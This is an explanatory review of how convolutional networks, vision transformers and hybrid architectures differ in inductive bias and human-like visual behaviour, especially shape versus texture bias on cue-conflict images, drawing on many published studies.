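# Network architecture and human-like visual features: CNNs, vision transformers and hybrids compared

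## Inductive bias, human-likeness and the networks compared

Computer vision researchers build neural networks that name the objects in photographs. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of example images. The best networks now equal or beat people on many recognition tests. They may still identify objects differently from people, but ordinary photographs rarely reveal this because an object's outline, surface and usual surroundings all point to the same answer.

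Pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects can show which cue a person or network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Most people call it a cat. ResNet-50, a standard CNN at the time, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and divided nearly all the rest between the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan. Across all the cue-conflict images, 95.9% of the human answers that matched either cue matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Researchers still argue about the cause of this gap, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) attributes part of it to the design of the images and of the screen on which people answered.

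ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network, a type that dominated the field until about 2020. Vision transformers have since taken over much of the field, and hybrids combine the two designs. These families differ in architecture, the layout of units and connections that a designer fixes before training. If ResNet-50's architecture led it to favour texture, such as elephant skin, another architecture might lead a network to favour shape, such as a cat's outline. Choosing the right architecture would then be a fairly simple way to get human-like vision.

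### Inductive bias

Training images never fully determine what a network learns, because many different rules can give the right answer on every image. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, give line fitting as an example. Anyone who fits a straight line to scattered points assumes that the underlying relation is straight. A handful of points is enough if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, adding more points won't correct the line.

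The same thing happens with pictures. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made images that each showed a star or a moon on a blank canvas. In the 4,000 training images, stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the other two. The researchers trained two small networks on these images. One was convolutional and the other was fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, with a separate weight for each. Both classified all the training images correctly. When they then tested the networks on images where the shapes could appear anywhere on the canvas, the fully connected network's accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, while the convolutional network's stayed at 100%.

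The fully connected network had learned where stars appear. The convolutional network could hardly have done so, because it applied the same filters across the whole canvas and then averaged their responses over all positions, which discards most information about location. But it could have scored perfectly without using shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars and counting white pixels would have been enough to pass the test. Ruling this out would require varying the sizes as well.

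Architecture made the difference here because the two networks were otherwise trained in the same way. But it is only one source of inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues also list the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Battaglia and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for preferences that do not depend on the observed data. Even under that definition, architecture alone does not determine the bias. Researchers have given a single architecture very different biases by choosing its initial weights through meta-learning, a preliminary round of training over many tasks. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) builds on those results.

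### The families of network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over an image. Each filter covers a few pixels at a time, responds to a pattern such as an edge, and uses the same weights at every position. The next layer applies further filters to those responses, so units deeper in the network depend on larger regions of the image. This design builds in two assumptions, that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Both suit natural photographs. AlexNet, an early CNN, won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best entry, which was not a deep network. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe ResNets, a later line of CNNs, as dominant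 from 2015 to 2020.

The vision transformer (ViT) adapts a design from language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe a network that cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a list of numbers with a marker for its position. An operation called self-attention then lets every patch draw information from every other patch, from the first layer on. At the start of training, the position markers carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. The ViT still has some built-in assumptions. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out that cutting an image into patches already groups nearby pixels, and that all patches pass through the same weights. Unlike a CNN, however,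 the ViT has no fixed progression from small regions to large ones.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the difference between CNNs and transformers as one between hard and soft biases. A CNN's architecture rules out some solutions, whereas a transformer can represent them but tends towards simpler ones. A soft bias can have the larger effect in practice. Wilson cites measurements in which the responses of trained ViTs shifted with the image more closely than those of CNNs, even though convolution should guarantee this behaviour.

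Hybrids combine convolution, or attention limited to local windows, with wider attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues already tried one that fed the transformer a CNN's output instead of raw image patches. *CoAtNet* (2021) uses convolution in the early layers and attention in the later ones, which is meant to combine the CNN's ability to generalize with the transformer's greater capacity. The Swin transformer instead confines attention to windows and shifts them between successive blocks so that information can cross their borders. *Iwin Transformer* (2025) tries to simplify this arrangement. CNNs have also borrowed from transformers. According to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), CNNs with large filters and modernized training recipes recovered much of the transformers' advantage, so some of the apparent benefit of attention came from other factors.

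### Training data and objectives

ImageNet is the usual training set in this literature. Its standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a larger version, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,000 categories. Google's in-house JFT collection has 303 million images. Web-scale image-text datasets pair pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them, so networks train on loose descriptions instead of a fixed list of categories.

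The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes. In supervised training, it is the match between the network's output and the correct label. Self-supervised training uses no labels; one common version hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. Image-text contrastive training, used to train the CLIP models, increases the match between an image and its own caption and decreases its match with other captions. Generative training teaches a network to produce images, for instance by removing noise step by step, as diffusion models do.

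None of these objectives is tied to one architecture. Nguyen and colleagues trained closely related transformers to classify pictures, to reconstruct hidden parts of them and to generate images by diffusion. The objective also has its own effect on which features a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If elephant skin is enough to identify elephants in the training photographs, the loss does little to make the network learn their outline.

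### Four kinds of human-likeness

A network can resemble people in the answers it gives, in the images it gets wrong, in the evidence it relies on, or in which objects it treats as similar. Researchers study the evidence with cue-conflict images, or with maps of the regions that contribute most to recognition. They test similarity by showing three images and asking which one does not belong.

A model can resemble people on one of these measures but not on another. Two observers who each name 90 out of 100 pictures correctly have the same accuracy, yet they may share all ten of their errors or none. Error consistency measures how far their errors overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) warns that a model could therefore score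 high by getting the shape right on a few images and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports answers, errors and cue use separately for such reasons.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on recognizing 80 silhouettes and compared them with ten human observers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those agreed with people about which silhouettes were hard as well as people agreed with one another. CLIP came close to that level of agreement at roughly human accuracy, while SigLIP, another contrastive image-text model, was more accurate than people but shared little of their error pattern. Models were also ranked by agreement with people on each of four tasks, and the rankings from different tasks correlated at between 0.15 and 0.62. Eighty silhouettes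 make a small test, but the gap between accuracy and agreement with people is too wide for a few odd images to explain.

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found an average correlation of 0.198 among 69 measures, for the 80 models that had scores on all of them. This average includes comparisons with brain recordings, so it understates the agreement between some behavioural tests, and behavioural measures that use the same dataset correlate strongly. The similarity between human and model attention maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure, though with 42 models and a strict statistical threshold, the analysis could have missed a modest relation. Still, a high shape score is not safe evidence that a network relies on the same parts of an image as people do.

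### Human-likeness and AI alignment

Vision researchers often call these similarities "alignment", which can be confused with AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. They treat the alignment of behaviour and of values separately, and report that systems with more similar representations do not always behave more similarly.

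Two cases that Geirhos and colleagues describe show why the distinction matters. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays recognized which hospital had taken the scan, partly from a metal token in the picture, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. It ignored the evidence a doctor would use, so using more human-like evidence would have helped. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, by contrast, gave answers that were too human-like, because it learned from past human decisions and reproduced their preference for men. In medicine, designers may also want a system that catches what doctors miss, and that system would have to differ from people on those images.

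### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison can show how much architecture affects each measure of human-likeness, because the models differ in architecture but share the same training data, objective and other factors. Comparisons of popular models seldom can. ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer, for example, differ in architecture, but also in the source and number of their training images, their objective, their training recipe and usually their size. Any of these could account for a difference in shape bias.

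The accuracy figures that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the first ViTs show how misleading such contrasts can be. A large ViT trained on JFT reached 87.76% on ImageNet, and a large ResNet trained on the same data reached 87.54%. The same ViT reached 85.30% when trained on ImageNet-21k, so changing the data affected the score about eleven times as much as changing the architecture. The two JFT models were not properly matched either, since the ResNet used more than fourteen times as much computing time. The researchers also cautioned that training schedules and optimizer settings affect how efficiently a network learns.

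Matching can also isolate the effects of other factors. Geirhos and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture but trained it on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape bias rose from 22% with the ordinary pictures to 81%. Evidently, a convolutional architecture does not force a network to rely on texture. The result does not show how much a different architecture would have changed the shape bias with the original pictures.

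Even a carefully matched comparison has limits, because an identical training recipe may favour the family it was first tuned for, and the size of the dataset can reverse the outcome. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet without strong regularization (the usual safeguards against memorizing the training set) fell a few percentage points behind ResNets of similar size, but caught up or pulled ahead when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. A comparison at one scale therefore measures the effect of architecture only at that scale.

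## What convolution, attention and hybrid designs build in

Convolution and self-attention differ in how far information travels within a single layer, which is the main reason to expect them to favour different features. A network that combined information only over short distances could recognize elephant skin from a small patch of a photograph, but would struggle with the outline of a cat that runs across most of the image.

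### Convolution

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, usually 3×3. At each position, the layer multiplies nine neighbouring values by the nine weights and adds the products. A filter with +1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right gives zero on a uniform surface and a strong response at a vertical edge. A layer contains many filters, each producing its own map of responses.

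A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so its responses shift when the image does. Researchers call this translation equivariance. Pooling replaces groups of neighbouring responses with their maximum or average, which makes the output less sensitive to exact position. ResNet-50 ends by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image, as did the small convolutional network in the star-and-moon experiment.

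A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In the first 3×3 layer, this field is 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units, and the outermost of these reach one pixel further on each side, so its field is 5 pixels wide. If the filters move one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), each further layer adds two pixels, so a stack of n layers covers a square 2n+1 pixels wide. Five layers cover 11×11 pixels.

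At that rate it would take 112 layers to cover an image 224 pixels wide. Real networks need fewer layers because they shrink their feature maps. After one halving, neighbouring units lie two pixels apart in the original image, so the next 3×3 layer widens the receptive field by four pixels instead of two. ResNet-50 halves its maps five times, and the receptive fields of its last units are wider than the image.

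Some pixels in a unit's receptive field affect it more than others. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly a small change at each pixel affected a unit. In ResNets, the influential region was highly local in early layers and grew gradually with depth.

### Self-attention

A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches, arranged in a 14×14 grid, with each patch 16 pixels on a side. A learned matrix converts the 768 numbers in each patch (16×16 pixels in three colour channels) into a vector. Most ViTs add one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information for the final answer.

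In self-attention, the network computes three new vectors from each patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches, and the better the match, the more of that patch's value it takes. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked as Q, K and V,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result for each patch is therefore a weighted average of values from the whole image, even in the first layer.

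A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. ViT-Base, a common size, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. After each attention step, a small fully connected network (the MLP) processes every patch separately with the same weights. Skip connections add each step's input to its output, so information can also pass through unchanged.

A trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, whereas attention computes its weights from the content of each image's patches. That content does not include a patch's location, so without added position information, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs. Learned vectors called position embeddings provide this information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings and that the rows and columns of the grid were recognizable in them.

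Patch size determines how finely the network divides the image. An image of H×W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. For a 224×224 image, halving P from 16 to 8 raises the number of patches from 196 to 784 and the number of patch pairs to compare about sixteenfold. Patch size also sets the smallest region that attention can single out, since one weight applies to everything in a patch.

Attention can also imitate convolution. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier proof that an attention layer with nine heads can reproduce any 3×3 convolution if it has suitable information about relative position. Each head attends to one of the nine positions in the filter. A transformer can therefore learn to work locally, but its design doesn't require it to.

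### Locality and texture

The best evidence that short-range features are enough for ImageNet comes from BagNets, which use only such features. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. A BagNet computes the evidence for each category separately in every small square of the image, then averages it over all squares, so rearranging the squares would not change its answer.

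A BagNet using squares of 17×17 pixels had the correct category among its five best guesses for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet. With squares of 33×33 pixels, roughly 2% of the image's area, this rose to 87.6%. Some features were far from what a person would choose. For example, BagNets often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera.

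A plausible explanation for texture bias is that a CNN's early layers can respond only to local patterns, those patterns are nearly sufficient for the task, and the usual training loss does little to make the network use anything else. But not all local features are textures. Much of the BagNets' evidence lay along the edges of objects and, in animals, on the eyes and legs. These are small pieces of shape, and a BagNet can use them but not their arrangement.

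An ordinary CNN can combine information from distant parts of an image, because its later layers cover the whole image. Brendel and Bethge tested whether this happens by masking several separated squares, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, which scores small patches independently, the separate effects add up. They nearly did in VGG-16, an older CNN, when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. The deeper networks evidently also used evidence outside the small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest, because masking the top 100 left the leading category with an average probability of 0.263 in ResNet-50 and 0.371 in ResNet-152, compared with 0.151 in VGG-16.

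Enough local operations in sequence can carry information a long way. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) shows this in video transformers. The researchers kept only the half of the attention heads with the shortest reach, or only the half with the longest, and then disturbed one part of the input. In early layers, distant positions responded more strongly with the long-range heads, but deeper in the network the response with the short-range heads gradually became the stronger one. The experiment measured how far a disturbance spreads, not which features the network recognizes, but it is evidence against assuming that local layers restrict a network to local information.

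Locality makes it easy for a CNN to rely on texture but does not force it to. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, and it favoured shape even though it had the same receptive fields as an ordinary ResNet-50.

### What trained transformers do with their freedom

Raghu and colleagues measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In ViTs trained on JFT, the lowest layers contained both short-range and long-range heads, while in the highest layers every head was long-range. Larger ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not develop short-range heads in their early layers, and they were also much less accurate. With enough data, then, the transformers learned some of the local processing that a CNN has built in.

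The early long-range heads produced features less like those in a ResNet's lower layers. The researchers compared groups of heads in the ViT's first block with those layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers represent the same images as similar to one another. The most local heads resembled the ResNet most, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew. The same measure showed that a ViT's lower and higher layers were much alike, whereas a ResNet's fell into distinct stages. About the lowest quarter of the ViT's layers corresponded to the lower half of the ResNet's.

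That uniformity comes partly from attention and partly from skip connections. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before and after that block no longer resembled each other.

Later work found that attention does not shift steadily from mixed to global. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-Base models trained in six ways. In all six, attention was relatively long-range at first and became more local around layers 3 to 6. It then became longer-range again in models trained with labels, captions or contrastive objectives, but stayed shorter-range in those trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. *Growing to See* (2026) found that with DINOv3, a recent self-supervised method, attention was most local around layer 11 under standard training, but around layers 3 to 6 if the network grew during training.

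Walmer and colleagues also found that all six networks had heads that drew on a patch's immediate neighbour in one fixed direction. Such a head can help detect that one feature lies directly above or beside another. The networks had to learn this check, which any 3×3 filter performs automatically.

Altering the training images can also produce local attention, without a large dataset. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, and varied only how they altered the images and labels. The local attention came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The shortest attention distance of any head was at most 0.024 of the image diagonal with CutMix and at least 0.210 without it.

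On the 8×8 grid used in the experiment, the nearest neighbour is about 0.10 away, so a head with a distance of 0.024 or less puts most of its weight on its own patch. Such a head is local, but it does not compare neighbouring patches as a convolution does. The network was also tiny, with 2.4 million weights. Even so, the experiment shows that attention distance depends partly on the training recipe, whereas Raghu and colleagues had varied only the data and model size.

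A network can have long-range attention in its early layers without its final answer depending on global structure. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) scored how sensitive each head in supervised ViTs was to the overall arrangement of an image. In models of every size tested, sensitivity came close to its maximum in early layers and then declined with depth.

### Attention and convolution as frequency filters

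Park and Kim proposed instead that the important contrast is between smoothing and sharpening. Spatial frequency describes how quickly an image, or a map of responses, changes from place to place. Gradual shading has low frequency, while fine grain and sharp edges have high frequency. Attention averages with positive weights, which smooths out differences. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, so it can subtract one neighbour from another, as the edge filter does.

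In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim measured the frequencies in the response maps of trained networks. Attention layers weakened high frequencies, except in the earliest part of the ViT, where they strengthened them. Convolutions and the transformer's MLPs also strengthened high frequencies. When Park and Kim added noise of different frequencies to the images, ResNet was most vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. They concluded that attention is biased towards shape and convolution towards texture.

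That last step is the weakest. Texture is often fine-grained, but outlines are sharp edges and also contain high frequencies, and smoothing a map deep inside a network differs from blurring the image. The noise test is better evidence because it manipulates the image itself, but it compares only two families, which differ in several ways.

The claim about attention has mostly held up. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that attention blocks act as low-pass filters and dilute fine differences between patches as a network gets deeper. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, but finds that convolutions with larger filters also act as low-pass filters. If so, the contrast between attention and convolution is partly due to window size, and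 a CNN could gain some of attention's smoothing by using wider filters.

Attention tends to be low-pass overall, but not in everything it does. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) splits any set of attention weights into a uniform average over all patches and a remainder that carries the differences between patches. A head that puts all its weight on a single neighbour does no averaging, which may be why early layers can be an exception to this tendency.

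A transformer can have low-pass attention layers without being a low-pass filter as a whole. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) tracked the frequencies in patch representations through two ViTs of the same size: DINO, trained without labels, and DeiT-III, trained to classify. Attention did not raise the frequencies in either model. But in DeiT-III, the MLPs in blocks 5 to 8 raised them enough to make the representations increasingly noisy, while DINO's representations became smoother and followed the objects more closely. Other supervised ViTs showed the same pattern as DeiT-III.

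Wróbel and colleagues then retrained only the MLPs and the final classifier of DeiT-III, with a penalty on rising frequencies, and left the weights in the attention layers unchanged. In the last layer's best head, the share of attention inside the box around the object rose from 66% to 86%, compared with 79% for DINO. Where attention falls in the image evidently depends on the rest of the network and on its training.

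Park and Kim also questioned whether transformers benefit from long-range attention at all. On CIFAR-100, they trained a ViT with an 8×8 grid of patches and limited each patch's attention to a 5×5 neighbourhood. This network did better than the unrestricted one on both training and test images. They credit attention's success to weights that adapt to each image, not to its range. But CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a 5×5 neighbourhood already covers a large part of the picture.

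Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the poor results of ViTs on small datasets to overfitting, which means learning the training images too closely. An overfitted network should do well on its training images, but Park and Kim's unrestricted ViT did worse on them than the restricted one. Park and Kim argue that too much freedom makes the network harder to train. They used strong image augmentation, which itself prevents overfitting, so both explanations could be right under different conditions.

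### What each hybrid adds

The Swin transformer restores locality and the CNN's progression from small regions to large ones. The model (*Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) first divides a 224-pixel image into a 56×56 grid of 4×4-pixel patches. Attention then compares each patch only with the 49 patches in its 7×7 window, instead of all 3,136. The windows shift by about half their width from one block to the next.

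Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of patches into one. The grid shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, where a single window covers the whole image. Attention therefore becomes global only in the last stage, after a series of local steps much like those in a CNN. Swin also adds a learned bias for relative position to the attention scores, so the distance and direction between two patches can affect how strongly they interact.

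Other hybrids keep convolutional layers. Park and Kim cite *CMT* (2021) as a design that uses convolution in early stages and attention in later ones, and that also adds convolutions to the transformer's MLPs. Using convolution early fits their finding that early attention behaves like convolution. Their own hybrid, AlterNet, divides a CNN into stages and puts attention at the end of each one. It outperformed ordinary CNNs on CIFAR-100, where plain ViTs do worse than CNNs.

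ConViT starts out close to a CNN and can move away from it during training. In the first 10 of its 12 blocks, each head blends two sets of attention weights:

A = (1 − g) · (weights from content) + g · (weights from position)

The positional weights start in the pattern of a convolutional filter. The gate g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that starts at about 0.73, so position outweighs content at first. Training can lower g in any head where content is more useful. ConViT was more accurate on ImageNet than DeiT, the comparable plain transformer, and its advantage was larger with less training data. The convolutional pattern is a soft bias in Wilson's sense, because training can move any head away from it.

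A smaller change is to replace the step that cuts the image into patches. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) uses five to seven ordinary convolutional layers instead, and removes one transformer block to keep the amount of computation the same. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) finds that such layers make training more stable and the patch vectors more varied. The layers may also do work that attention would otherwise have to learn. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw fewer highly local attention heads when a ResNet came before the transformer. The accuracy advantage of that hybrid disappeared in larger models.

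ConvNeXt has no attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) redesigned a standard CNN with choices familiar from transformers, including 7×7 filters, which are as wide as Swin's windows, and a first layer that cuts the image into patches. ConvNeXt reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet and outperformed Swin at detecting and outlining objects. It is therefore better to compare with a ViT than ResNet-50 is, because ResNet-50 differs from a ViT in age as well as in its use of convolution.

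### What the mechanisms predict

If the use of shape depends on how much of the image each layer can draw on, ViTs should use shape more than CNNs trained on the same images for the same objective, and CNNs with wide filters should fall in between. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, suggest that local convolution explains why ConvNeXt was more biased towards texture than a ViT, although the gap was much smaller between CLIP-trained versions. If the use of shape depends on assembling local parts into larger ones, hybrids such as Swin could do better than plain ViTs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, report that such local-to-global mechanisms help with shape.

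The mechanisms suggest that CNNs should tend to fail on the same images as other CNNs, and ViTs on the same images as other ViTs. Results from BagNets give a reason to expect this effect to be small. Roughly the same categories were hard for a BagNet limited to 33-pixel squares as for full CNNs, even though the BagNet could not use the arrangement of parts. The comparison was between categories, not individual images, but it suggests that training data may influence errors more than reach does. Neither mechanism gives a reason to expect a network's errors to match people's.

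The predictions are weakest about where in an image a model's evidence lies. A CNN that relies on local features should depend on small, scattered regions that contribute more or less independently, while early global attention makes it easier to combine distant parts of an object. A ViT's later layers also preserve each patch's location more precisely than a ResNet's do. But Raghu and colleagues found that much of this precision disappeared when they trained a ViT to average its patches, as a ResNet does, instead of using a class token. A difference between the two families in where their evidence lies could therefore come from how they produce an answer rather than from convolution or attention.

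## Shape and texture scores of CNNs, transformers and hybrids

The cue-conflict test, which uses images such as a cat with elephant skin, is the usual way to check whether ViTs rely on shape more than CNNs do. ViTs have usually scored higher for shape than CNNs trained with labels, but the lead disappears with image-text training, and a few CNNs score higher than most transformers.

### How the test works

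Geirhos and colleagues first turned photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. CNNs recognized these much less accurately than people did. This could mean that the networks depended on texture, or just that the pictures were too unlike the photographs in their training set. The researchers therefore wanted images that statistically resembled natural photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

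They made them with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the content of one picture with the style of another. It adjusts an image step by step, using the responses of a trained CNN as a guide. To keep the cat's outline in place, it matches the responses at each position to those for the cat photograph. To add elephant skin, it matches the correlations between filters to those for a picture of the skin. If filters i and j respond with strengths Fᵢ(p) and Fⱼ(p) at position p, their correlation is

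Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

The objects belonged to 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, bottle and clock. Each category had three textures and ten photographs of objects on a white background. For animals, the textures were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they were often many copies of the object side by side, so a "bottle texture" was a picture full of bottles. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 test images, 80 per category.

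People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise. The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and said there was no right answer. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers mapped these choices to the same 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

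As a formula, the score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape in 300 images, the texture in 700 and something else in the remaining 280. Its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 700), or 30%, although it named the shape in only 23% of all the images. A network that guessed at random would score about 50%, because it would name the shape and the texture equally often. A score near 50% can mean that a network uses both cues or that it recognizes neither. Critics have also objected to the images themselves.

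### Differences among CNNs

In the original experiment, people scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The CNNs differed widely, with AlexNet scoring two and a half times as high as VGG-16 even though both were trained on ImageNet labels.

Kim and colleagues later tested 14 CNNs, all trained with labels on standard ImageNet, with random cropping as the only change to the images. Their scores ranged from 0.8% for a BagNet limited to 17-pixel squares to 55.8% for Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. These scores use each network's first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The usual method, which restricts the choice to the test's own categories, changed the CNNs' scores by about six points at most.

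Receptive field size explains some of this spread. The three BagNets, which cannot combine information over more than 33 pixels, scored 5% or less. Four versions of VGG, with receptive fields of 150 to 268 pixels, scored between 7.5% and 13.7%, and five ResNets with wider fields scored between 19.1% and 27.0%. This order fits the idea that seeing more of the image at once helps a network use shape. But AlexNet scored 20.0%, higher than every VGG, with a field of only 167 pixels. Inception-v3 scored more than twice as high as ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 has a slightly wider receptive field.

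The same architecture can get different scores in different studies. With the usual restricted choice, Kim and colleagues obtained 22.2% for ResNet-50, almost exactly the 2018 figure, but 26.4% for AlexNet, compared with 42.9% in 2018. The two studies may have used differently trained copies of AlexNet. A difference of a few points between networks from different studies is therefore weak evidence about their architectures.

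### Matched CNNs and transformers

In the first comparisons, transformers clearly outscored CNNs on shape bias. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in traditional CNNs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared 52 models, found the same. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), a large ViT scored 55.4% and ResNet-50 26.2%.

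That ViT had 304 million weights, many times more than ResNet-50. In the same study, DeiT-tiny, a transformer with about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-50, scored 29.4%, only three points above the CNN. Attention alone therefore probably explains little of the large ViT's lead.

Vishniakov and colleagues made a much closer comparison, pairing ConvNeXt, the modernized CNN, with a ViT that is nearly the same size (89 and 87 million weights) and needs a similar amount of computation. Both networks had trained with labels on ImageNet-21k and then on the standard ImageNet, where both reached 85.5% accuracy. Shape bias was 39.8% for the ViT and 33.3% for ConvNeXt.

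The researchers also compared a ViT and a ConvNeXt of the same sizes after CLIP training on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images from the web. Their scores were nearly equal, at 46.4% for the ViT and 45.9% for the ConvNeXt. The difference amounts to at most about six of the 1,280 images.

The two kinds of training produced more different results in larger networks. With labels, the ViT's lead grew from 6.5 points to 11.5 in the Large versions and 15.8 in the largest ones (57.1% against 41.3%). With CLIP training, ConvNeXt led instead, by 3.0 points in the Large versions and 8.5 in the largest (67.0% against 58.5%). The larger CLIP models also trained on more data, the two-billion-image LAION-2B, but the CNN and ViT in each pair used the same dataset.

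The largest ViT had 632 million weights and the largest ConvNeXt had 350 million. This difference may have helped the ViT in the comparison of networks trained with labels, but the 304-million-weight ViT also beat the largest ConvNeXt there, by ten points. Under CLIP training, the smaller network did better.

Vishniakov and colleagues tested networks that others had already trained, so they could not control the number or quality of the images each had seen. They also had only one network for each combination of size, architecture and training, so they could not measure how much retraining the same network would change its scores. Chance could explain the half-point gap, and perhaps the three-point one, but it is less likely to explain a lead that grows steadily with size, in one direction when networks are trained on labels and in the other when they are trained with CLIP.

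### The effect of scale

Within a family, bigger networks usually score higher on shape bias. The supervised ViTs that Vishniakov and colleagues tested rose from 35.0% at 22 million weights to 57.1% at 632 million, with the same training data and objective. ConvNeXt rose from 28.1% at 29 million weights to 41.3% at 350 million. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* found no relationship between shape bias and the number of weights, but it compared networks from a mixture of families, where other differences can hide the effect of size.

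Google researchers trained ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights, on about four billion labelled images from an enlarged JFT collection and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), the version that takes 384-pixel images had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model at the time and nine points below the human score.

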